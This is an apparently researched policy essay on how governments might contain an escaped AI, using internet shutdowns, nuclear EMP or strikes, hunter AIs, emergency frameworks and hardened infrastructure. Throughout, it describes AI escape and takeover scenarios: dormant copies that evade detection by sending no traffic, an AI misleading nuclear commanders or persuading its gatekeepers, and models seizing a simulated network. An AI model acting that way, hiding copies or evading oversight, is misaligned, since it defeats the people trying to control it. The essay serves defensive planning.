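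Exempting some businesses and keeping a domestic network running make a long shutdown bearable, but these exceptions would make it less effective against an AI. A government would most want to keep businesses such as cloud companies and banks online, and the AI might have copies running on their machines. A domestic network would also let copies within the country communicate.

Some people paid to get online in other ways. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that Tehran residents at times paid about $7.50 for a gigabyte of data, roughly 100 times the price after the shutdown ended. At that rate, moving the files of Kimi K3 would cost about $12,000, a little more than a week's rent for the chips needed to run one copy. High prices would deter most families long before they deterred an AI with any money, though a shortage of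 network capacity would affect both.

### What it would cost

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that Egypt's internet shutdown cost the country $18 million a day, or $90 million in all, according to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011). The OECD warned that the longer-term damage could be greater because foreign companies would no longer trust the country's networks.

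Iran's losses were larger. The country's communications minister put the direct cost at $35.7 million a day, according to the Iranian American advocacy group NIAC. An official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce gave a similar direct figure and a total of $70–80 million a day including indirect damage, the broadcaster RFE/RL reports. Over 87 days, that total comes to $6–7 billion. Small businesses suffered badly, including those of village women who sold food and handmade clothes online.

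A shutdown in a richer country would cost much more. An older estimate from the consultancy Deloitte is $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people in a highly connected country. For the United States, that rate comes to about $800 million a day, or roughly 1 percent of what the country produces in a day.

This seems far too low for a shutdown that also stopped traffic inside the country. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety, traffic control and the armed forces among the things that depend on the internet. Offices may catch up on a lost day's work, but a water company that can't control its pumps may be unable to supply water in the meantime. Iran's economy could use its domestic network for most of the war, and both Egypt and Iran could rely on countries that were still online, which would not be possible in a global shutdown.

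Such harm might still be worth accepting to prevent a catastrophe, particularly if the shutdown lasted only a day or two. It matters more if the shutdown has to last until people have found every copy of the AI, because nobody could say in advance how long that would take.

### Disconnected copies are still there

Egypt's shutdown also let Dainotti and colleagues observe unwanted software when its network disappeared. They measured Egyptian traffic with a network telescope, a large block of unused internet addresses. Nobody has a good reason to send anything there, so most of what arrives comes from malicious programs looking for new computers to infect. The biggest source in Egypt was Conficker, the worm that outlasted years of attempts to clean it up.

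Conficker kept searching during Egypt's shutdown, and some of its traffic still got out, because a network may still be able to send data even when outside computers can't reach it. Other infected machines in Egypt belonged to a botnet. While the country was offline, the botnet started a large coordinated search of the internet from thousands of computers elsewhere. The Egyptian machines apparently couldn't receive their orders, so they joined in only after Egypt reconnected.

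The shutdown cut the infected machines off from the botnet's controllers while it lasted, but didn't remove the software from any of them. An escaped AI might be harder to contain, since its copies wouldn't have to wait for orders and could still affect anything on the same local network.

People would then have to hunt for the copies without the internet, which Vermeer names as a limit of the whole approach. Investigators in different countries would need to share lists of suspect machines and tools for checking them, and reach the owners of thousands of small computer rooms. Telephones might not help much, since IODA notes that even landline calls in Iran were limited and intermittent in January 2026. Governments and armies have radios and separate networks, but the owner of a few racks of chips in another country probably doesn't.

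A shutdown would also remove one of the best ways to find copies. Investigators often discover unwanted software from the traffic it sends, as the Egyptian measurements illustrate, but a disconnected copy sends nothing that an outsider could see.

A shutdown might make some copies easier for data centre staff to find. A data centre that serves customers over the internet has little to do once they can't reach it, so staff might notice a machine that was still busy. They would have to rule out ordinary jobs that didn't need a connection, such as training runs. A copy that avoided attention by doing nothing would be harmless while it stayed idle.

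Reconnection might be the most dangerous moment, since any copy the search had missed could start spreading again. The safest approach would be to reconnect a little at a time, checking each network first. Iran has done something similar for political reasons, restoring approved services before general access. Cloudflare (2026) found that on the day Iran's second shutdown ended, traffic reached only 40 percent of its peak from earlier in the year, and more than nine-tenths of web requests came from Tehran. But governments would be under great pressure to hurry. Iran's blackout continued for almost seven weeks after the ceasefire of April 8, and a democratic government might find it hard to keep people offline that long to stop copies that might not exist.

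### Cutting only some of the connections

The case for a partial disconnection is stronger. A handful of the more than 1,500 exchange points carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. They include large ones in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and northern Virginia. One 2016 estimate was that 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic passed through data centres in a single Virginia county. That figure is old and very uncertain, but traffic is clearly concentrated in a few places. Vermeer thinks that losing the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of undersea cables would disrupt a large majority of traffic.

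The remaining traffic would move to slower routes, so copies of an AI could still communicate, but with much less capacity. How much this would hinder them depends on what they need to send. The table gives rough transfer times at three connection speeds, in megabits per second.

| What a copy sends | 100 megabits | 10 megabits | 1 megabit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3's files (1.56 terabytes) | 1.4 days | 2 weeks | Nearly 5 months |
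| Qwen3.5-122B's files (119 gigabytes) | 2.6 hours | 1 day | 11 days |
| A page of text | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |

Slower links would therefore do much more to stop a large model from spreading than to stop existing copies from planning together. Vermeer expects a partial disconnection to hamper both. He is probably right about data-heavy coordination, such as training a new model across several sites, but copies that only needed to exchange instructions could do so with very little bandwidth.

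The effect would also be uneven. Undersea cables carry more than 99 percent of internet traffic between continents, so without them, that traffic would be limited to what satellites could carry. Traffic inside a country would suffer less, and a copy could still spread at full speed within one data centre. A partial disconnection would hinder the spread between regions without removing the copies already there. If a copy of Kimi K3 needed months to reach another continent, people in each region could search their machines and remove copies with less risk that others would arrive from abroad to replace them.

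People in each region could meanwhile keep using their local networks to search for the AI, run hospitals and make payments, as long as these didn't depend on computers overseas. Many services do, because cloud companies often keep a service's data in one country and its customers' accounts in another. The damage would still be enormous, though probably less than from a full shutdown.

A partial disconnection would still need several governments to act together, since only one of the five exchanges listed above is in the United States. But getting five governments to agree is far more realistic than getting nearly every government to agree. Disconnecting a single company or data centre needs no foreign agreement, and people could do it early, while an AI had only a few copies.

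## Would nuclear weapons stop it?

Nuclear weapons could destroy most of the computing power that a large escaped AI runs on. They almost certainly couldn't destroy every copy of the AI, and firing them could start a war as harmful as anything the AI was likely to do. One proposal is to detonate them so high above the ground that the blast reaches nobody, in the hope that the high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) disables electronics over a wide area. Another is to hit data centres, power plants or chip factories directly.

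A nuclear strike on a building would certainly destroy the machines inside, but somebody would have to know which building to hit. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would also reach machines that nobody had found, though it might not break them.

### What the pulse damages

A high nuclear explosion produces a very fast pulse and then a much slower one. Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report* explains that the fast pulse builds up in 2.5 billionths of a second and can reach 50,000 volts per metre at the worst spot on the ground. Any piece of metal in that field acts as an aerial. A conductor one centimetre long picks up about

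50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,

which Vermeer says could be enough to ruin small electronic components. Longer wires collect more of the energy, so equipment attached to a long cable is in the most danger.

The slow pulse lasts from a second to several minutes, and its strength is only tens of volts per kilometre. It would produce less than a thousandth of a volt in the same centimetre of metal, so it can't hurt a chip directly. But at 35 volts per kilometre, a power line 100 kilometres long would pick up 3,500 volts. That drives a steady current through the transformers at either end, which can overheat, and the voltage across a whole region may collapse. (Between the two comes a pulse much like nearby lightning, which engineers expect to do little harm to the grid.)

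The fast pulse therefore threatens the AI's chips, and the slow one threatens its power supply. Vermeer focuses on the fast pulse. He treats the slow pulse's effects mainly as collateral damage, though he notes that future work might treat cutting off the AI's power as a goal in itself.

### Streetlights in Honolulu

The best-known evidence comes from Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test. On the night of July 8, 1962, Hawaiian time, a 1.4-megaton bomb exploded 400 kilometres above the Pacific, near Johnston Atoll. Some streetlights in Honolulu, 1,445 kilometres away, went out.

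*Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?* (Vittitoe, 1989), written for Sandia National Laboratories, examines the surviving records. About 30 strings of lights had failed, roughly 1 percent of the system's lights. A severe storm typically knocked out about four strings. In each failed string, the pulse had burned through a fuse smaller than a quarter-dollar coin but damaged no bulbs or other parts. Repairing a string took about five minutes. Hawaii's telephones, radio and television kept working.

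Vittitoe calculated that the pulse could have produced just enough voltage to burn out these fuses, and only in wires at the right angle, which is consistent with most strings surviving. The field in Honolulu was about 5,600 volts per metre, a ninth of the worst case. Vittitoe thinks a similar explosion would produce a stronger field over the central United States.

Starfish Prime gives evidence to both sides of the argument about HEMP. The single bomb damaged equipment well over a thousand kilometres away, but it damaged very little, and crews repaired it quickly. Honolulu in 1962 also had hardly any of the electronics an AI needs. Soviet tests over Kazakhstan around the same time reportedly damaged communications and power supplies, which is more worrying because those explosions were over land with long cables. Starfish Prime also left a belt of radiation in space that damaged satellites,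 so people would probably lose some of their satellites if they used HEMP against an AI.

### The 2019 experiments

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which American utilities fund, spent three years testing what an electromagnetic pulse would do to the grid. It concentrated on relays, the devices that detect faults on power lines and disconnect them. According to *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019), researchers exposed some relays to the fast pulse itself and sent surges into others through their wiring. They also measured how well the small buildings that house relays keep a pulse out.

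The relays withstood direct exposure better than the team had expected, but surges through the wiring damaged them at lower voltages than expected. In simulations, the cables also picked up more voltage than expected. Buildings with metal on all six sides protected the relays best, and their protection was adequate.

EPRI estimated that a pulse peaking at 25,000 volts per metre would damage or disrupt relays at about 5 percent of the places where transmission lines end, and that a pulse peaking at 50,000 volts per metre would do so at 15 percent. EPRI (2019) concluded that the fast and slow pulses together could black out a region but not the whole country, and would do minimal damage to large transformers. It expected power to come back about as quickly as after other big blackouts if utilities had already installed protection against the fast pulse.

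The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government and industry specialists, thought this far too optimistic. Its critique, *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (OTH Journal, 2019), objects that EPRI assumed a single weapon, exploding where it wouldn't produce the strongest fields. EPRI also used a slow pulse of 35 volts per kilometre, although a congressional commission had recommended preparing for 85. The commission's tests had disrupted or damaged relays at 3,000 to 5,000 volts, while EPRI's relays failed only at 15,000 to 80,000.

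The task force also challenged EPRI's prediction by comparing it with the 2003 blackout, which started when trees touched power lines and left about 50 million people in the American northeast and Canada without electricity. EPRI predicted that a nuclear pulse would cut off only about 40 percent as much demand, even though the pulse would make relays fail at thousands of points at once. That does seem hard to believe, although EPRI acknowledged that it didn't know how a grid full of damaged relays would behave.

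EPRI also warned against reading too much into its results. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton points out that the team studied only the transmission system, whereas a real pulse "would hit everything".

The dispute matters less for an escaped AI than for the grid. If the task force is right, a pulse would be more likely to cut off the AI's electricity, but it would cut off everyone else's too. If EPRI is right, the pulse would cause a regional blackout, and most large data centres stayed on through the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Either way, the experiments suggest that electronics in a metal building, away from long cables, are among the hardest things to damage.

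### How many explosions it would take

Vermeer estimates that one explosion produces a strong pulse, more than three-quarters of the peak, over about 100,000 square kilometres, an area the size of South Korea. A weaker pulse would reach more than ten times as far in area, but over most of that it would be below half strength. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, so a strong pulse everywhere would take

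8,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 80 explosions.

Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100. For the world, he assumes the strong pulse has to cover only a tenth of the land, or 15 million square kilometres, which would take 150 explosions. Covering all the land would take 1,500. The explosions also couldn't all happen at once, because each one disturbs the upper atmosphere, and nobody knows how long the next would have to wait for it to recover.

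The strong pulse would then have to get through walls. Vermeer cites official guidance that a building with metal siding and no windows provides 20 decibels of shielding. Decibels are a logarithmic scale, on which 20 means that the field inside is a tenth as strong:

10^(20 ÷ 20) = 10.

At the worst spot, a metal-clad building would cut the field from 50,000 volts per metre outside to 5,000 inside, so a one-centimetre conductor would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. A server inside would be exposed to a slightly weaker field than the streetlights were in Honolulu. Brick and concrete provide less shielding than metal, but still a significant amount. Military sites built to withstand an electromagnetic pulse have far more shielding.

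A data centre has weak points that this calculation leaves out. Its electricity comes in on metal cables, which can pick up a pulse, unlike the glass fibres that bring in most of its data, and much of its cooling equipment stands outside. It seems quite possible that a pulse would spare the chips but still shut down the data centre by breaking the controls for the pumps and fans. The AI couldn't run there until a crew repaired them. EPRI tested grid equipment rather than AI servers, so this is a guess.

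### The four assumptions

Vermeer argues that a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) would be a workable answer to a rogue AI only if four assumptions held: the pulse does enough damage, there are enough suitable weapons, the attack hurts the AI more than it hurts people, and nobody retaliates with nuclear weapons. He thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially if the attack has to work worldwide.

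The damage from the pulse would depend on how each machine is built, what it is connected to, which way its wires run and whether it is switched on. Vermeer thinks the only way to find out whether the damage would be enough is to set off a real pulse. A government would therefore be using its most dangerous weapons without knowing whether they would work.

The number of weapons is a smaller problem. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that nine countries had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026. Subtracting their figure for Russia from their total for the two largest arsenals gives about 3,700 for the United States, so 150 explosions would use about 4 percent of the American stockpile. But the warheads must also have suitable designs, and missiles must be able to deliver them to the right places. A government attacking only known data centres would need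 fewer warheads, but it could then probably use something less drastic.

Kristensen and Korda say that nuclear states now use AI in many of the systems that command their forces, and that this use is highly secret. People usually assume that the AI does supporting jobs, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and has no part in deciding to launch. If that is true, an escaped AI trying to interfere with the weapons might find it easier to mislead the people in charge than to disable the missiles.

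The attack would also have to hurt the AI more than it hurts people, which is harder to achieve. People would need electricity, communications and computers to find whatever survived the pulse, and Vermeer warns that an attack would be extremely counterproductive if the AI came back from backups or had shielded robots. A pulse strong enough to ruin equipment inside data centres would also do even more damage to less protected equipment, such as a water company's pumps.

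Estimates of the harm to people vary widely. According to some reports, nine in ten Americans would die in the long blackout after a HEMP attack. Utility Dive quotes Horton as saying that EPRI's research didn't show that. But EPRI studied only one explosion, and Vermeer calculates that dozens would be needed over the United States alone, so EPRI's reassurance doesn't apply to an attack that large. The United States would have to detonate many of its weapons above its own territory because most of the world's AI chips are there.

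### Retaliation

Vermeer expects that if the United States set off nuclear explosions over Russia or China to disable an AI, it would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. Armies have long expected a nuclear attack to begin with an electromagnetic pulse, because it could blind radars and cut communications before the main strike. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so the target country's leaders would have to decide whether to fire back before they knew what the attack was for.

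Russia came close to making this mistake in January 1995. Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, perhaps sent to blind their radars with a high-altitude explosion. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket came down harmlessly near Svalbard. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached the radar crews.

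That was one unarmed rocket in a fairly friendly period. A president who wanted to launch 150 missiles at a rogue AI would first have to explain them to every nuclear state, perhaps over communications the AI had broken into. Several of those states might doubt that an AI was responsible for anything. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 with no replacement, ending the declarations that went with it.

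If all the nuclear states agreed to the explosions, they would not have to fear retaliation, but they would also lose most of their reason for the explosions. They could instead cut off the power in their own countries and send people into their own data centres. HEMP's only remaining advantage would be that it could also reach hidden machines with their own generators, but those might well be the machines shielded by metal buildings.

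### Hitting targets on the ground

Direct strikes avoid the uncertainty about shielding, since no ordinary data centre would survive a nearby nuclear explosion. They would also kill people nearby, and many data centres are in or near big cities, including London and Frankfurt. An explosion near the ground spreads radioactive fallout, and smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Some climate researchers estimate that the famine after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill billions, while others expect much less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere.

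The table compares numbers of targets with the world's 9,745 usable warheads, assuming one warhead per target. The count in the first row comes from Epoch AI's map, and the others are approximate.

| Target | Number in the world | Share of usable warheads |
|---|---|---|
| The largest known AI sites | 86 | 1% |
| Factories for the most advanced chips | A few dozen at most | Under 1% |
| Very large data centres of all kinds | Over 1,000 | Over 10% |
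| All commercial data centres | Over 10,000 | Over 100% |
| Power plants | About 35,000 | About 360% |

One warhead could destroy several sites in a place like northern Virginia, where data centres stand side by side. A government could also bring down a grid without destroying every power plant. But no country has all the world's warheads, and only about 4,000 are deployed on missiles and at air bases.

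Existing nuclear arsenals are easily big enough to destroy the largest AI sites and the advanced chip industry, but much too small to destroy every place an AI might hide. At the end of 2025, smaller owners of AI chips had enough to run about 145,000 copies of Kimi K3. If each copy had its own site, there would be about 15 possible hiding places for every usable warhead, even before counting the ordinary computers that can run a small model. Once somebody had found which of those sites the AI was using, police could usually switch off the machines there.

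### What would be left

The stored copies would be the hardest to destroy. An electromagnetic pulse does less damage to a device that is switched off and has no long wires attached, so a drive in a drawer would probably survive unless a weapon exploded nearby. RAND's extinction study found that some people would probably survive a nuclear war. Copies of a file could too, since they can be spread just as widely and don't need food.

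Many chips would probably survive too. If strikes destroyed 99 percent of the about 42 million H100-equivalents that the world may have by the end of 2026, the remaining 420,000 could hold about 13,000 copies of Kimi K3. If 8 percent of the surviving chips failed each year, it would take about 30 years before too few were left to hold a thousand copies.

Electricity and maintenance would be much scarcer. Those 13,000 copies would draw nearly 600 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. Most of the surviving chips would be in buildings with no power, and the AI would soon need people to get the machines running again, except at the few sites with their own solar power.

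A large nuclear attack would almost certainly stop chip production, even if no warhead hit a chip factory, because the war would cut off the factories' power and supplies. An AI running at a very large scale wouldn't survive the attack either. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Losing any one of these should stop it from operating globally, though some of them are enough on their own for it to survive in one place.

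A nuclear attack might reduce a worldwide system to a few isolated copies with no income and no new hardware. Gruetzemacher calls this containment, and insists that people must then neutralise the threat before they relax. Dormant copies could start again, as they could after an internet shutdown. After a nuclear war, the people searching for those copies would have fewer laboratories and telephones to work with, and many other urgent problems to deal with.

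### When strikes could work

Nuclear strikes would be most likely to work soon after the AI escaped, if it were running in only a few large data centres, investigators knew which ones, and it hadn't yet copied itself elsewhere. At that stage, it would need thousands of chips to do anything dangerous and, without robots, would rely on people to run its power stations and replace broken parts. Destroying those data centres would probably stop it. Even if investigators had missed one copy, destroying the advanced chip factories as well would make it very difficult for that copy to build up a large system again.

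People would have an advantage after a nuclear attack. Survivors can grow food, repair a generator and teach their children to do the same, while an AI without robots can't even replace a broken fan in the computer it runs on. If the alternative were extinction, a government might reasonably accept terrible losses to gain that advantage. In Gruetzemacher's most severe class of response to a hostile AI, which includes shutting down power and production, catastrophic harm is acceptable if it prevents something worse.

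The case for nuclear strikes starts to fail once the AI has a copy that nobody knows about. Strikes can then only contain it, and people have to keep searching for as long as the file might exist. An open-weight model reaches this point the day its developer releases it. The case fails completely once machines can power and repair themselves without people. Strikes would then do more harm to people than to the AI, because people would lose the industry they depend on while the AI could rebuild its own. No existing robots come close to this, so today's AI systems all still depend on people for power and repairs.

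But an AI is also easiest to stop by other means early on, while it runs at only a few known sites. The owner can switch it off, the government can cut the power, and if the government refuses, another country can use conventional weapons. Nuclear strikes would help only if the sites were in a country that wouldn't close them and could keep conventional forces out, or if the AI was deep underground. The evidence that the AI was dangerous would also be weakest at this stage, because the AI might not have harmed anyone yet.

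A country strong enough to protect those sites from a conventional attack would probably have nuclear weapons, or an ally that has them. China, for example, has about 620 warheads by Kristensen and Korda's estimate, and more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia.

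## Would opposing AI systems or advance planning help?

Power cuts, internet shutdowns and nuclear weapons would all hurt people as well as the AI, because people depend on the same machines. An AI built to hunt down the escaped one might do much less damage. But nobody is publicly known to have built such a system, and one capable of defeating the escaped AI might itself be hard to control. Advance planning is less speculative and would probably help more, but most of it has to happen before a dangerous AI spreads, and governments have done very little.

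### Sending one AI after another

Vermeer considers two kinds of tool AI, which are narrow systems built for one job with little or no independence. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to a colleague, would spread to the machines a rogue AI was using and compete with it for computing power by keeping the chips busy with useless calculations. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for the rogue AI on those machines and remove it. Digital vermin could only slow the rogue AI down, but a hunter/killer AI might get rid of it, which an internet shutdown can't do and a nuclear pulse probably can't.

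Either tool would have to spread through other people's computers without permission, much as malware does. An unknown programmer tried a simple version of this in August 2003 by releasing Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, from Windows computers and installed Microsoft's fix. Welchia had a built-in expiry date, but it still produced so much traffic that it disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and Air Canada's check-in desks, which its author presumably didn't intend.

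Vermeer would like digital vermin to have an off switch so that people could remove them afterwards. He treats this as optional because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

Controlling a hunter AI is harder because a rogue AI would adapt when people moved against it. The hunter would have to adapt too, perhaps faster than anyone could check its decisions. Vermeer thinks it may be impossible for a hunter to be both strong enough to win and reliably under human control. Other AI systems could supervise it, but their restrictions might leave it unable to compete with the rogue AI.

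The defenders' main advantage is computing power. A rogue AI has to run on machines that people are trying to take back, while a government or company could give the hunter whole data centres. If OpenAI had lent a tenth of the chips it was using in December 2025, the hunter would have had about 174,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times as many as a rogue AI with a thousand copies of Kimi K3. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions, provided that more computing power makes an AI more capable.

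The hunter also needs more freedom when it has more machines to clean. If a person took ten minutes to approve each removal, a thousand copies would take 167 hours, which 20 people could finish in a long working day. A million infected home computers would take the same 20 people more than four years. So people could closely control a hunter that was chasing a large model that needs racks of chips, but they would have to give it much more freedom against a small model that runs on ordinary computers.

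A more general AI might defend better than a narrow tool, but its loyalty would matter more. Karnofsky's scenario assumes that AI systems work together against people, in which case a capable defensive AI would make things worse. Lifland expects loyal AIs to help catch an escaped one. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* concludes that it is uncertain whether AIs that do what their owners want could protect everyone from equally powerful hostile ones. If attackers have the advantage, people could be in danger even after researchers solve alignment.

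### Why RAND's analysis favours tool AI

Vermeer judges tool AI more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown. Tool AI would act on the rogue AI itself, so it should do less damage to the power and communications that people need. It wouldn't look like the start of a nuclear war, and the United States wouldn't have to take control of foreign network companies. The defenders could also assume that the hacking skills the tool needs already exist, since the rogue AI would have them.

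This is a low bar, because Vermeer thinks the other two options would probably fail. Tool AI may look better partly because so little is known about it. Engineers can calculate how many explosions it would take to cover a continent, and the result is discouraging, but nobody can yet do a similar calculation for a hunter/killer AI. Vermeer also says it is too early to work out most of the technical requirements for digital vermin. A detailed design for either might have just as many problems as the other options.

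Vermeer recommends layering the options. Tool AI would attack the rogue AI first, then an internet shutdown would stop whatever survived from spreading or coordinating. A nuclear pulse would be the last resort, particularly if the AI had robots. Each layer could make up for weaknesses in the others, but he warns that even all of them together might not be enough.

The order matters because a shutdown that isolated the rogue AI's copies would also cut the hunter off from them. Gruetzemacher would mostly reverse Vermeer's order. He thinks people should first contain the AI by cutting off its computing power, networks or electricity, since tool AI can't contain it as quickly, and then use hunters to remove what is left. His order seems better if the AI is spreading fast, and Vermeer's if the hunter needs the internet to reach its targets. Disconnecting only some regions or networks might limit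 the spread and still let the hunter reach its targets.

Planning could also allow options that Vermeer left out because they need other countries' help. If governments agreed on a response in advance, each could close data centres and isolate networks on its own territory, which would do less damage than a single worldwide attack.

### A plan for three levels of emergency

In RAND's exercise, officials had no ready list of machines to switch off or protect. Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, is meant to settle some of these choices in advance. It covers only disasters in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and it separates accidents from cases in which an AI deliberately works against people.

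For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. American stock exchanges already use them, pausing trading for 15 minutes when a leading share index falls 7 percent in a day. An AI working against people could adapt to an automatic rule, so officials would increase the pressure step by step, holding each step until they were sure the AI was contained.

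| Class | Response to an AI working against people | Response to an accident | Who would have to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic off switches, human checks | Usually the developer or the data centre |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Splitting or closing networks, denying the AI chips, international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, limits on computing | National security officials, or regulators with powers agreed in advance |
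| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Closing power and production, even at catastrophic cost | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders | The highest political leaders, after very confident verification |

The framework requires higher-level approval for more damaging responses, but it doesn't name the offices that would decide. A Class 2 response could affect food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher suggests that governments may also need rules for when nobody can reach the people in charge.

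His rule for choosing a class is that the incident's damage should roughly equal the damage from the response. If closing networks would cost $1 trillion, officials would do it once the AI had caused about that much harm. Following this rule literally would often mean acting too late, because an AI that was quietly spreading might have done almost no damage yet, even though it was about to do a great deal. Officials would do better to compare the damage from a shutdown with the harm they expected it to prevent.

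The framework handles this better where it sorts hostile AIs by capability and by how deeply they are embedded in infrastructure. A capable AI that has only just escaped still depends on a few identifiable machines, so Gruetzemacher treats this short period as especially urgent. A swarm of weaker AIs could be hard to remove because of their number. An AI that is both capable and deeply embedded is the worst case, while a weak one that hasn't spread is a nuisance.

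Gruetzemacher acknowledges large gaps in the framework. It doesn't cover how people would detect an incident or verify its cause, which the 2026 incidents suggest could take weeks. It also includes little about how countries would work together, and the boundaries between its classes are vague.

### Decisions that governments can't reverse

The best time to act is probably before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and grades how easy each would be to reverse.

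| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms that need much less computing power | Existing chips that nobody can track | Ways to defeat the monitoring of chips |
| New methods that make training limits useless | Too many chip makers to monitor | Political influence of AI companies |
| Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Effective training across scattered sites | Countries refusing inspection |
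| The weights of such a model get out | Failure of limits on AI research | No credible punishment for breaking the rules |
| Release of AIs that can run and copy themselves | Society's dependence on AI | |
| | A more divided world, or war between the great powers | |

The categories are Barnett's judgements, and some are debatable. A very powerful company, for example, may be harder to restrain than "reversible" suggests. The connections between the developments are more informative than the categories. Barnett thinks that eight of the other 14 developments, including countries refusing inspection, could directly lead to somebody training a dangerous model. A government could let inspectors in a year later, but it couldn't undo what a developer had trained in the meantime.

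Barnett uses "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to cover any model that could do great harm itself, help build another model that could, or be modified to do either. A model that was very good at AI research might therefore count even if it had never behaved badly.

Deleting a dangerous model might not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and later let inspectors compare its remaining uranium with production records. This worked because nobody can copy uranium. A developer could delete a thousand copies of a model in front of inspectors and keep another on a portable drive, and there would be no missing material for them to detect.

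Barnett argues that even tamper-proof training records wouldn't prove that a developer had deleted every copy of its model, because somebody might have extracted the weights from the chips without leaving a trace in those records. Watching the developer afterwards would help only if no copy had left before the surveillance began. A government that had deleted its model would therefore have trouble convincing a suspicious rival. The rival might keep its own model as insurance, and the first government might then regret the deletion.

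The same problem would complicate the end of an emergency. Gruetzemacher wants people to keep restrictions in place until they have verified that the threat is over. If nobody can verify that every copy is gone, the restrictions could become permanent. He mentions that people could be almost certain the threat was over if they left some systems disconnected indefinitely or replaced the network and computing equipment. Both would be so expensive that governments would probably accept some remaining risk instead. A useful plan would set the acceptable level of risk in advance.

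Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. Besides tracking chips, he recommends limiting who can buy chip-making equipment, protecting whistleblowers, putting inspectors in AI companies, and having the United States and China exchange information about their data centres. A sceptic could reply that if nobody can locate the threshold, governments could use it to justify almost any restriction at any time. That objection is stronger against banning research than against keeping a register of chips, which would cost relatively little and be useful even if the danger never arose.

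### Making infrastructure harder to attack

People could tolerate an escaped AI that survived but couldn't do much harm. One way to limit the harm is hardening, which means protecting important systems such as power stations, weapons and laboratories so that an attacker can't easily use or damage them.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that safeguards could work even against a superintelligence, because physics and mathematics limit what anyone can compute, learn from a message or do to the physical world. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, trying to keep a message from an AI called AIvan. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment, use stronger codes and finally turn to a one-time pad.

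A one-time pad for a single yes-or-no message is simple enough to work out by hand. Let the message *m* be 1 for "shut down" and 0 for "keep running", and toss a coin to choose a secret key *k*, also 0 or 1. Alice sends

*c* = *m* + *k*, writing 0 if the sum is 2.

If AIvan intercepts a 1, the message could be 1 with a key of 0, or 0 with a key of 1. The coin makes these keys equally likely, so AIvan learns nothing about the message from the 1, however clever it is. Bob knows the key and can subtract it to recover the message. A longer message needs a separate coin toss for each digit, and nobody may use the same key twice.

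AIvan could still try to persuade Alice to reveal the message. In five text conversations in the 2000s, Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and persuaded three of the other players to let him out. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion may fail or expose the AI, and that systems can require several people to agree. If an AI had a 60 percent chance of persuading each of four people, and each decided independently, it would have a 13 percent chance of persuading them all (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). At 10 percent each, the chance would be one in 10,000. The chances would be higher if one lie, such as a fake order from their boss, could fool all four.

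Vermeer and Heitzenrater want attacks to take enough time and resources that people can notice and respond. They don't claim that any defence would be perfect. Gruetzemacher builds on this work with two examples. Robots could have hardware that stops them from working unless people regularly renew their permission. Large power stations could have manual shutdown controls that no hacker could override, and require two people to restart.

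The case against hardening is that real systems are much messier than a one-time pad. Even if a code is mathematically unbreakable, people may install it incorrectly or leave another way in. Stuxnet, a worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium plant around 2009, even though the plant's control computers weren't connected to the internet. OpenAI's models also took over AISI's better-secured simulated network in every completed run, though nobody was defending it.

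The amount of work is another problem. The world has about 35,000 power plants. If a team needed a month to secure each one, a thousand teams would take almost three years, and they would still have to secure water systems, hospitals and weapons. AI might improve a great deal in that time. Hardening also does little against an AI that people have put in charge of the systems, as in *AI 2027*, and it can't block kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

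These objections make a convincing case that hardening can't make the world safe from every AI, however capable, but a weaker case against protecting the most dangerous systems first. An escaped AI may also be no more capable than the systems defending against it, particularly after a few months in hiding.

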